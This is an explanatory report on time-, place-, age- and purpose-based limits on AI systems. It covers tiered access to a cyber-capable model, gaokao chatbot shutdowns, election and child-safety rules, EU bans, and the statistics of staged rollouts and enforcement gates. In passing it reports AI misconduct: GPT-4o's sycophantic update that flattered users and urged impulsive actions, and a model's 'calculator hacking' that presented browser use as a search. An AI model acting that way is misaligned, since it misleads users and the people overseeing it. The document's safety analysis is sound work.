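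An application process with published criteria is fairer than a private list. Anthropic moved toward one in stages. In August it made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, one of its products, and announced plans to expand its verification program, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it opened three tiers of access to applicants. Existing Glasswing members moved into the highest tier, so the organizations Anthropic had picked early kept much of their advantage.

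### Fable for everyone, Mythos by application

The current versions date from November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organizations have to apply to use Mythos 5.2, through either a cybersecurity program or a life sciences program.

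Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out how the cybersecurity program works. Individual researchers can apply too, but only for the lowest tier.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
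| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Suppose a hospital's security team suspects a flaw in its patient database. Defense Access would let the team use Mythos to confirm the flaw is real. If the hospital wants its own team of testers to write an exploit and break in, it needs Red Team Access. It almost certainly couldn't get Specialized Access, since Anthropic reserves that tier for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and reviews applications with the US government.

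An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also prove that it does red-team work. A company with its own testers could, for example, submit a security certificate and a redacted test report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These requirements should keep out most impostors, but they also exclude some capable newcomers.

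Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions. It counts an organization's administrators as users, so a company with 74 testers and two administrators who aren't testers would exceed the limit of 75. All the company's workspaces would lose access until it removed someone. Other conditions depend more on trust. For example, an organization has to state that it runs background checks on its staff, which is much harder for Anthropic to confirm than the number of accounts.

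Proof of identity also doesn't show what someone intends to do. A verified tester could attack a system without permission, or someone could steal the tester's account. Anthropic therefore prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It generally keeps records of use to look for abuse, and it can withdraw access if it finds a violation.

Approval normally covers only an organization's work on its own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Mythos for clients, and its staff must run the model and review the results before handing them over. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves, because those customers would be using Mythos without having been verified.

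## What happens when AI functions are limited by date, hour, age or purpose?

Anthropic checks who its customers are before it lets them use the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.2. Chinese AI companies can't check whether each of their users is sitting an exam, so for a few hours each June they switch off one function for the whole country.

### Four days in June

The gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, is the main factor in deciding which university a student attends. About 13.4 million people took it in 2025 (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*). During exam hours that year, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao accepted photos but wouldn't answer questions about pictures of test papers. Without these restrictions, a candidate with a hidden phone could have photographed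 a question and had an answer within seconds.

The companies restricted their tools again in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reported that the companies would block answers to photographed questions only while the exam was in progress, between June 7 and June 10, and would still answer everyday questions. Homework apps for schoolchildren would restrict their answers too.

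*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (Wu and Huo, 2026) describes how two reporters tested the limit outside an exam site in Shenzhen. At 8:30 on the first morning, half an hour before the first paper, they sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock exam. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed for the exam and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, the same screenshot produced an error message about unacceptable content. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused to help.

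One screenshot is a small test, but it shows that four popular chatbots had the limit in place at the right time. It is much harder to find out whether the limit reduced cheating, because candidates who tried to get help and were blocked are unlikely to report it.

The gaokao suits this kind of restriction unusually well. The dates are public months ahead, and the misuse nearly always takes the same form, a picture of an exam question. Most importantly, a stolen answer is useless once the candidates have handed in their papers, so the companies can restore the function that afternoon without enabling cheating.

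The restriction also blocks everyone else who wants help with a photographed question. In 2025 these included some university students, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025). Like Anthropic under the June directive, the companies couldn't distinguish the people they wanted to block from other users, but they withheld only one function for a few hours.

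Some Chinese internet users asked whether the limit was needed, because exam halls already have signal jammers and software that looks for suspicious behavior. A candidate who brings a phone into the room is cheating even if it is switched off. Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams, but efforts are needed*, reported that Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, replied in effect that AI could magnify the smallest loophole in these arrangements. Switching off the AI functions matters only when someone has smuggled a phone past the guards, and it doesn't affect a model that a helper outside has downloaded, but it is still worth doing because it imposes so little burden.

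### Ninety days before a vote

Limits on AI can be tied to an election date, which is known in advance. Since January 2024, South Korea's Public Official Election Act has banned realistic AI-made images, sound and video in campaigning during the 90 days before an election, even if the material is honest and clearly labeled. Before the 90-day period, campaigners may use such material if they label it.

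Some of the harm does occur close to the vote, when there is little time to correct a fake. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to take part.

But a ban that applies only shortly before an election can start too late. A Texas law from 2019 forbids certain deceptive videos within 30 days of an election. Federal law requires states to send ballots to soldiers and other voters overseas at least 45 days before a federal election, so a Texan soldier in Germany could vote two weeks before the ban starts. A fake released in the spring can also damage a candidate's reputation and lose her votes in the autumn. South Korea's rule would apply to someone who reposted the fake within 90 days of the election, but many voters would already have seen it by then.

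California's AB 2839, signed in 2024, set a longer window. It covered deceptive election material for 120 days before a vote and, for some material about election officials and voting equipment, 60 days afterwards. Christopher Kohls, who had made a video parodying Kamala Harris, sued. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such material.

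The time limit didn't save California's law because the main objection was to what it prohibited, and a parody is still protected speech 30 days before an election. A shorter window would have restricted less speech overall, but it would still have covered the weeks when political speech matters most. The exam switch-off doesn't have this problem because nobody has a special need to photograph homework during the gaokao.

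Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required people who publish deepfakes to label them, under rules described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The requirement applies all year, so the EU doesn't have to choose which dates to cover. It leaves room for parody, but its weakness is that people trying to swing an election with a deepfake are the least likely to label it.

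### Children and chatbots

Limits for children apply every day and take several forms. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent set quiet hours for a teenager's ChatGPT account and turn off functions such as voice mode and image generation. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits from bereaved families. It capped open-ended chat for under-18s at two hours a day, then ended it for them in November 2025.

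California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires less. If the operator of a companion chatbot knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must, at least every three hours, remind the user that it isn't human and suggest taking a break, but the user can ignore the reminder and keep talking.

The right limit depends on the danger. If a child is losing sleep, quiet hours address that directly. But a two-hour cap would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a distressed child to hurt herself, since that could happen in the first ten minutes. Character.AI's later decision to close the function fits that danger much better than its cap did.

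A legal limit on hours of use may not reduce them, even where that is its only aim. The largest study of this concerns video games in China. From November 2019, companies had to stop under-18s from playing online for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

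*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) draws on play records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in China by about 2.4 billion player profiles, from 11 weeks before the 2019 rule began to 11 weeks after. The researchers counted a profile as playing heavily in any week when it logged more than four hours a day on six days. They later repeated the analysis for the 2021 rule.

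| Rule | Heavy play, before | Heavy play, after | Average weekly play, before | Average weekly play, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.77% | 0.88% | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 | 0.44% | 0.59% | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play went up slightly both times. Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the 2019 rule didn't work. They don't conclude that it backfired, because heavy play rose more over the same weeks in several countries without such a rule, including Belgium and Poland. They also found no significant change when they compared Chinese accounts with accounts elsewhere in East Asia.

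They may be right, but the data offer limited support because Unity's records don't include players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of Unity's heavy players, and the 2019 rule had stopped every one of them, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Heavy play varied by far more than that from week to week before the rule began.

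The researchers also decided in advance to treat a change as meaningful only if it doubled the odds of heavy play. The equivalent decline would halve those odds, and a rule covering such a small group could hardly do that. So the study is good evidence that gaming as a whole didn't decline, but much weaker evidence about children.

By contrast, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about the 2021 rule of 2,715 young people, whose average age was just under 11. It found that 93.6% complied and that average play fell from 60.12 to 43.52 minutes a day.

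These two results are hard to reconcile. Three permitted hours a week come to about 26 minutes a day, so the average child reported playing well over the legal maximum even after the rule. Public holidays would add a little to the permitted time. Zhou and colleagues note that the figures may include offline games, which could account for the rest of the excess. Ten-year-olds also may not always answer truthfully when asked whether they obey a government rule.

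South Korea barred under-16s from online games from midnight until early morning between 2011 and 2021, then repealed the law. An earlier analysis cited by Zendle and colleagues suggested that the law hadn't reduced playing time, but that analysis relied on players' own reports.

Limits on chatbots would resemble limits on games mostly in being hard to enforce. A child can borrow a parent's account for a game or a chatbot. Unity's records contained more than a million games, many from small developers who would struggle to verify anyone's age, and a child locked out of a Tencent game could move to one of those. A handful of companies make the most popular chatbots and could be held to a rule, but there are also many small companion apps.

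The results on playing time apply less well to AI. Chinese regulators treated hours of play as the problem, but an hour with a chatbot might be algebra practice or a conversation that no child should have. Researchers testing whether quiet hours help should measure sleep in children whose ages are known.

### Finding one face in a crowd

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these rules in tying a permission to a particular occasion. It generally forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, meaning software that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people as they walk past a camera. Police may use it in three situations:

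- They are looking for a missing person, or for a specific victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- They are trying to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- They are trying to find someone suspected of one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the use must have limits of time, place and person. It is also allowed only if the member state has passed its own law permitting it, and a state can permit less than the Act does or nothing at all.

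Suppose police believe that a kidnapper will take a girl through a city's main station between four and ten this evening. Before the search starts, they must ask a judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to authorize it. The authorization might let them use the station's cameras for those six hours to look for the girl and the suspect. If police want to search the airport tomorrow, they need a new authorization.

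In an urgent case, the police can start a search and request authorization within 24 hours, so the search at the station could be over before a judge reads the request. If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The deletion rule removes much of the incentive to search first and justify it later, though it can't undo the scanning.

The limit on persons restricts whom police may look for, but the software still has to scan everyone who walks through the station to find two people. The limits on time and place protect the other passengers by making the searches rare and short. These limits apply only to live searches, since the Act has separate and looser rules for searching recorded footage.

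Each of these permissions expires automatically, like San Francisco's robot permits. California instead put an end date on a restriction. AB 1215 barred police from using face recognition with body cameras for three years from January 2020. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state senate in 2022. The ban expired on January 1, 2023, and nobody had to show that the technology had become more accurate or that police had adopted better rules for it.

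An end date probably makes a moratorium easier to pass, because opponents know they only have to wait. It can also be useful if legislators gather evidence in the meantime and then have to vote on what they find. But in California, supporters had to win a second vote to keep the moratorium, so opponents could end it by preventing that vote. If legislators want the decision to depend on evidence, they could keep the ban in place until someone meets a stated test, as California's DMV did when it took Waymo's cars off freeways.

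### A purpose barred at all hours

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images of them, and on AI systems that produce sexual images of children. The ban is not limited to particular hours or places, and it has no end date.

Limits on time or place seem unlikely to help. If the apps could run only outside school hours, a boy at home could still make a picture of a classmate in the evening, and everyone in her class could have it by morning. The picture can go on hurting her for years, wherever she lives, whereas an exam answer loses its value when the exam ends. The apps also have little legitimate use that a permitted period would preserve, unlike photo answers or face recognition.

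Consent changes whether an intimate image is harmful, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes it the central condition of its ban on such images. The ban applies to realistic depictions of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly agreed to them. It doesn't cover cartoons, nudes of people who don't exist, or medical images made with the patient's consent. For sexual images of children, consent is no defense. The law makes a narrow exception for activities such as police investigations and testing whether a model's safeguards work.

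General image generators posed a harder question because they can make such pictures although nobody built them for that. The law bans a company from offering one in the EU if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the pictures without significant technical changes, and if it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. Those safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering what it produces. A company can therefore keep selling an image generator if it adequately blocks this one use.

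Companies and other professional users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material, not if it produces the material by accident. The AI Act's definition of a user excludes purely personal activity, so the boy with his classmate's photograph would be subject to national criminal law instead.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That should worry a company with an image generator and a European office, but it may not worry the operator of an anonymous website much. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on December 3.

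One day is too short a time to judge a law. The Commission had already turned to companies it can reach more easily. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they were keeping sexualised deepfake apps from spreading on their platforms.

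## How much can a limited rollout show about safety?

For most AI systems, the usual argument for relaxing a limit is that people have used the system for a while and nothing has gone wrong. The strength of that argument depends on exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have appeared, such as miles driven or tasks completed.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance of failing, p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

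(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a system is used 1,000 times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be zero, but if it were above 3 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 uses would be less than 5%.

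Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed an average of 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than that average, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

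Testing safety on more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches them. That is still far more than the 50,000 miles that California requires in each testing phase for light vehicles. A car that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate more than 30 times the reported human rate. A fleet the size of Waymo's accumulates miles much faster, but only because regulators have already let it carry the public.

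### A million tasks a day

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose an AI agent service handles a million tasks a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000 a day, to a new version. The table shows how long the new version must run without a failure to rule out each of three failure rates, at different shares of the traffic.

| Share of tasks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
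| 1% | 3 days | 300 days | Over 8 years |
| 5% | 14 hours | 60 days | 600 days |
| 20% | 4 hours | 15 days | 150 days |
| 100% | 43 minutes | 3 days | 30 days |

A new version that runs for three days with 1% of users without a failure could still fail 100 times a day once everyone has it. That rate might be acceptable for clumsy emails but not for deleted databases.

Giving the new version to everyone would produce both evidence and any failures 100 times faster. A sensible compromise is to make each stage just long enough to rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable at the next. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, the service could expand the rollout to 5% and expect no more than about five failures a day.

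In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information out of small samples. They measured how likely each test question was to draw a harmful answer, even if it hadn't drawn one yet. They then fitted a line through the ten riskiest questions and extended it to predict the risk of the worst question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is impressive for so few questions, but the method assumes that people will later ask the same sorts of questions.

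A developer can also replay old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. This let them count the bad answers before any user saw one. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

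Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 but later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast was too low mostly because their simulation didn't match the real software closely enough.

The rule of three also applies to replayed conversations. OpenAI said the method couldn't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in a replay of one million.

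### Deciding when to widen

A company should write its rules for expanding a release before the release starts, when nobody can yet fit them to the results. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for doing this at Uber. In the paper's example, a new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with a day at each stage. Until the last stage, an equally large control group keeps the old version. Software compares the two groups on measures such as app crashes and completed orders, and depending on the results, the feature advances, stays where it is or goes back.

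A schedule of one day per stage is easy to understand but may not produce enough data. Uber's engineers could instead choose the smallest decline worth catching, say 2%, and keep the feature at each stage until the test could reliably detect a decline of that size. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, recommends similar automatic triggers for agents, including alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns of tool use.

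For the agent service, the rules might be:

- Widen from 1% to 5% after 30,000 tasks with no serious failure.
- Go back to the old version if the agent deletes a customer's data or spends money without permission.
- Stay at 1% while any report of a serious failure is still under investigation.

Going back after one failure can reject a version that is safe enough. Suppose the new version fails on average once in 100,000 tasks, ten times better than the service requires. It still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 30,000. The team could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 tasks to rule out the same rate of 1 in 10,000. This longer test would reject the better version only 8% of the time.

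The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Netflix engineers track how long a show takes to start after someone presses play. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) pointed out in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that an update can lengthen the longest waits without changing the average. They therefore compared the whole distribution of waiting times, which would catch a fault that hurts only people with slow connections.

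### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the team planned to widen the rollout after 30,000 tasks without a failure, but one task fails on the second day. The team extends the test to 47,000 tasks, sees no more failures and widens the rollout anyway. One failure in 47,000 tasks would have been good enough if the team had planned a test of that length, but extending the test gave the version a second chance to pass. If the version's true failure rate is one in 10,000 tasks, its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 8%, and every further extension would raise it more.

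The simplest correction is to divide the 5% between the looks in advance, which makes the test longer. With 2.5% for each of two looks, the team would need 37,000 tasks without a failure at the first look, or no more than one failure in 56,000 tasks at the second.

Checking the results repeatedly also causes false alarms when a team compares a new version with an old one. If the two are equally good, an ordinary significance test run once has a 5% chance of showing a difference. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, reported that continuous checking can more than double this chance over 10,000 samples. Someone who keeps checking for long enough is certain to find a "significant" difference that doesn't exist. Lindon and colleagues found that engineers at Netflix do check repeatedly, because they want to catch real faults early.

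Sequential tests let a team check results after every task while limiting the risk of a false alarm. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a gambler. She starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the new version is worse than the old one, at odds that would be fair if the two were equal. Her money grows when the new version does badly. If the two versions are equal, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. A team that raises an alarm only when she reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

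*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary tests with a sequential test on 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. It checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while the sequential test kept the false alarm rate below 5%. A sequential test generally needs stronger evidence at each check, but it can stop early when a fault is large, which is when stopping early matters most.

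If the team fixes a bug in the new version on the second day, the clean tasks from the first day were run on slightly different software. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that existing sequential monitors of this kind are valid only for one fixed model, and proposes a method that lets operators keep changing the system under auditable conditions. Without such a method, the cautious choice is to restart the count after each significant change.

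A team that fixes every failure it finds also needs to know how many kinds it hasn't found. An older method, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tasks. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 60,000 tasks, the chance that the next task reveals a new kind is about 1 in 5,000. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the team checks it. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. But the bound covers only the chance of a new kind of failure, not its severity, which could range from a typo to a wiped server.

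### When the next stage is different

A limited rollout's safety record predicts the next stage only if conditions are similar. Suppose a robotaxi company drives a million miles without a failure on nearly empty streets between midnight and 5 a.m. By the rule of three, it can be about 95% confident that its cars fail no more than once every 333,000 miles in those conditions. But perhaps the cars can fail only when a pedestrian steps into the road, which happens once every 10,000 miles at night and once every 100 miles in the afternoon. The company has then seen only about 100 such encounters, so it can't rule out a failure in 3% of them. In the afternoon, that rate would mean a failure about every 3,300 miles. The company should count encounters with pedestrians instead of miles.

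Software companies can make a limited rollout more representative by choosing users at random. A random 1% of users should resemble the other 99%, while hand-picked partners or volunteers may not. Zhao and colleagues warned that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still cause problems when it launches in every city. Even a random sample can't show how people will use a model a year later, once they have discovered what it can do.

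### Harm that arrives late

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if failures take longer to appear than the stage lasts. An agent might enter the wrong figure on a tax form in May, and the customer might not hear about it until the following spring. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many agent failures are visible in the log of the agent's steps but not in its final output. Checking those logs would catch some mistakes sooner, but not harm that develops in the user.

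In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

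The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A bigger trial of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. It would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of whether people liked the answers, but people often like flattery. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

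A slower rollout might have helped, since the sycophancy became clear within three days of use, but only if somebody had been looking for it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavior problems even when user trials look good. The second promise is more useful, because the next problem may be one that nobody has written a test for.

### One flaw, many copies

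The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, and every user of an agent service may get the same model.

Suppose the agent service's new version books the wrong time on days when the clocks change. The clocks change on two days a year, so a three-day trial has less than a 2% chance of including one of them. Releasing the version to 100% of users instead of 1% wouldn't improve that chance. For a flaw like this, the sample size is the number of days, and the team has to wait for a clock change or simulate one. The small release still limits the damage, since at most 10,000 tasks could go wrong that day instead of a million.

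The real sample size can also be the number of users, rather than the number of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's preview group of about 20 customers may have sent the model a huge number of requests. But whether its safeguards obstruct legitimate work depends largely on what a customer does, so requests from one company are not independent tests. Even if none of the 20 had any trouble, as many as 14% of similar customers might. Zhao and colleagues found that treating repeated actions by the same user as independent produced too many false alarms at Uber. Grouping the data by user brought the false alarm rate back below 5%.

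Having an agent check its own work runs into the same difficulty. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 task in 100 and an independent checker misses 1 mistake in 100, only 1 task in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But as *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) points out, repeated attempts by one model share its blind spots. In the worst case, the checker misses every mistake, and 1 task in 100 goes wrong unnoticed.

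### What happened with teenage drivers

Every American state has a staged rollout for new drivers, called graduated driver licensing. A teenager first drives with supervision, then alone with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and finally without those limits.

*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) analyzed fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. It compared places and periods that had both kinds of limit with those that had neither.

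| Age | Fatal crash rate with both limits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% lower to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% higher to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 together | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

Graduated licensing was associated with fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but an increase among 18-year-olds offset most of that benefit. MDedge quoted the researchers' estimate that since 1996 the programs had been associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. A study that stopped before drivers turned 18 would have missed the increase. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found 30% lower fatal crash rates under the best-rated laws, but its result covers only ages 15 to 17.

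*National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, Masten's 2011 dissertation, still estimated a net reduction of 544 in the number of drivers aged 16 to 19 involved in fatal crashes over 12 years. The licensing programs probably did some good overall, but much less than the figure for 16-year-olds suggests.

Masten thought the increase at 18 was most likely because some teenagers waited until then to get a license, when most states' rules would no longer apply to them, so more 18-year-olds were beginners. In California, fewer people got licenses at 16 and 17 after the program began and more got them at 18 and 19, which fits this explanation, but he lacked reliable figures for the rest of the country. The crash rates are also per teenager, not per mile, so some of the improvement at 16 may reflect less driving.

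The limits may also postpone learning among teenagers who do get licenses early. Someone barred from driving late at night or with friends gets little practice at either, and may first try both at once at 18. The crash data can't separate this effect from that of delayed licensing. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete driver training, did better on the licensing exam than applicants aged 18 to 24, who didn't have to. This suggests that people who wait may miss useful preparation, though the two groups surely differ in other ways.

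Restrictions can similarly postpone an AI system's learning. Engineers can't learn from a driverless car's freeway mistakes if it never drives on freeways. An agent limited to $20 purchases may have a spotless record that doesn't show how it would handle a $20,000 purchase.

But a teenager improves by driving, while a deployed model usually stays the same until its developer changes it. Nobody learns anything from keeping the model at 1% for another six months unless the developer studies what happens and uses the findings. When the developer does fix a mistake, every copy can have the fix at once, whereas each new 16-year-old must start from the beginning. An update can also remove an ability the previous version had, so a model's good record may not carry over to its successor the way a driver's experience carries over from age 17 to 18.

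## What makes a limit hold, and how does it fail?

A limit on an AI system needs a working mechanism to block uses outside the limit, and the people who control that mechanism need a reason to leave it on. Restricted driving licenses have a similar problem. A teenager who isn't allowed to drive at night can still start the car at midnight, and whether she does depends on who has the keys, how likely the police are to stop her and what she would lose if they did.

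### Five places for a gate

| Where the gate sits | Example | Who could switch it off | If it loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's procedures | A dispatcher approves each robot trip | The dispatcher or her manager | New trips stop, but robots already out may continue |
| Application | A travel app refuses fares over $500 | The app's developer | Depends on how the developer wrote it |
| Provider's server | Classifiers screen requests to a model | The provider | Users get no answer |
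| Device | A drone checks a stored map before take-off | The manufacturer, or an owner who alters the drone | The gate still works, but the map goes out of date |
| Physical surroundings | A concrete barrier closes a lane | Whoever controls the site | Nothing changes |

A gate on the provider's server is hard for users to remove because they don't control the server, but the provider can relax it at short notice. An application's gate is weaker if users can reach the same service another way, for example by booking on an airline's own website instead of through the application. A limit that allows no exceptions can also block people who need to get through, as a concrete barrier blocks an ambulance along with every other vehicle.

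Operators can combine gates, but two gates that rely on the same information may fail together. If Larkspur's dispatcher and its robots both use a map with the wrong boundary for the Harbor district, neither will catch the error.

### When the gate loses contact

If the network fails, a system that depends on a remote gate can stop, carry on or return to a safe state. Its designer should choose which in advance.

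Carrying on without a connection is risky because anyone could then escape the limit by breaking the connection. Dana's bank should refuse her agent's payment if the airline can't reach the gate. But stopping can be dangerous too. A Larkspur robot that loses its connection halfway across a road should finish crossing and wait on the sidewalk. Many drones fly back to their launch point when they lose the pilot's signal. A system that routes ambulance calls should probably keep working under its last valid settings until staff can take over.

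One compromise is a short permission that the system must keep renewing. With ten-minute permissions, a robot that has lost contact could run for up to ten minutes after the city suspended Larkspur's license. One-minute permissions would stop it sooner, but any outage longer than a minute would halt the whole fleet.

### Conditions that the system must judge

For some conditions, the information comes from a source outside the AI system, such as a clock that gives the date or a map that shows which roads are freeways. For others, the system has to interpret what it encounters and decide, for instance, whether a row of cones marks a closed lane or whether a request about a software flaw is defensive.

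When a system judges a condition itself, the weakness that made the limit necessary can also make the limit fail. Outside information, such as a map, can be wrong too, but its errors usually have nothing to do with the weaknesses of the car that uses it.

Suppose a driverless car fails to recognize one closed lane in 1,000 and drives into it. A rule against entering closed lanes would achieve nothing, because the car already avoids every closed lane it recognizes. If road crews also sent the car a list of closures, and the list omitted one closure in 20 independently of the car's own errors, the car would enter only about one closed lane in 20,000.

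Last summer, Waymo replaced a limit based on an outside condition with one based on a condition its cars' own software had to detect. The interim limit kept the cars off freeways, which required only a map. The permanent remedy was software to detect construction zones. This relied on the same ability that had failed in the spring, and it failed again in the fall.

Quartz (2026) described seven Waymo cars bypassing traffic cones in May. The cones were a weak physical barrier because they depend on drivers understanding them. A heavy truck parked across the lane would block a car whether or not its software recognized the closure.

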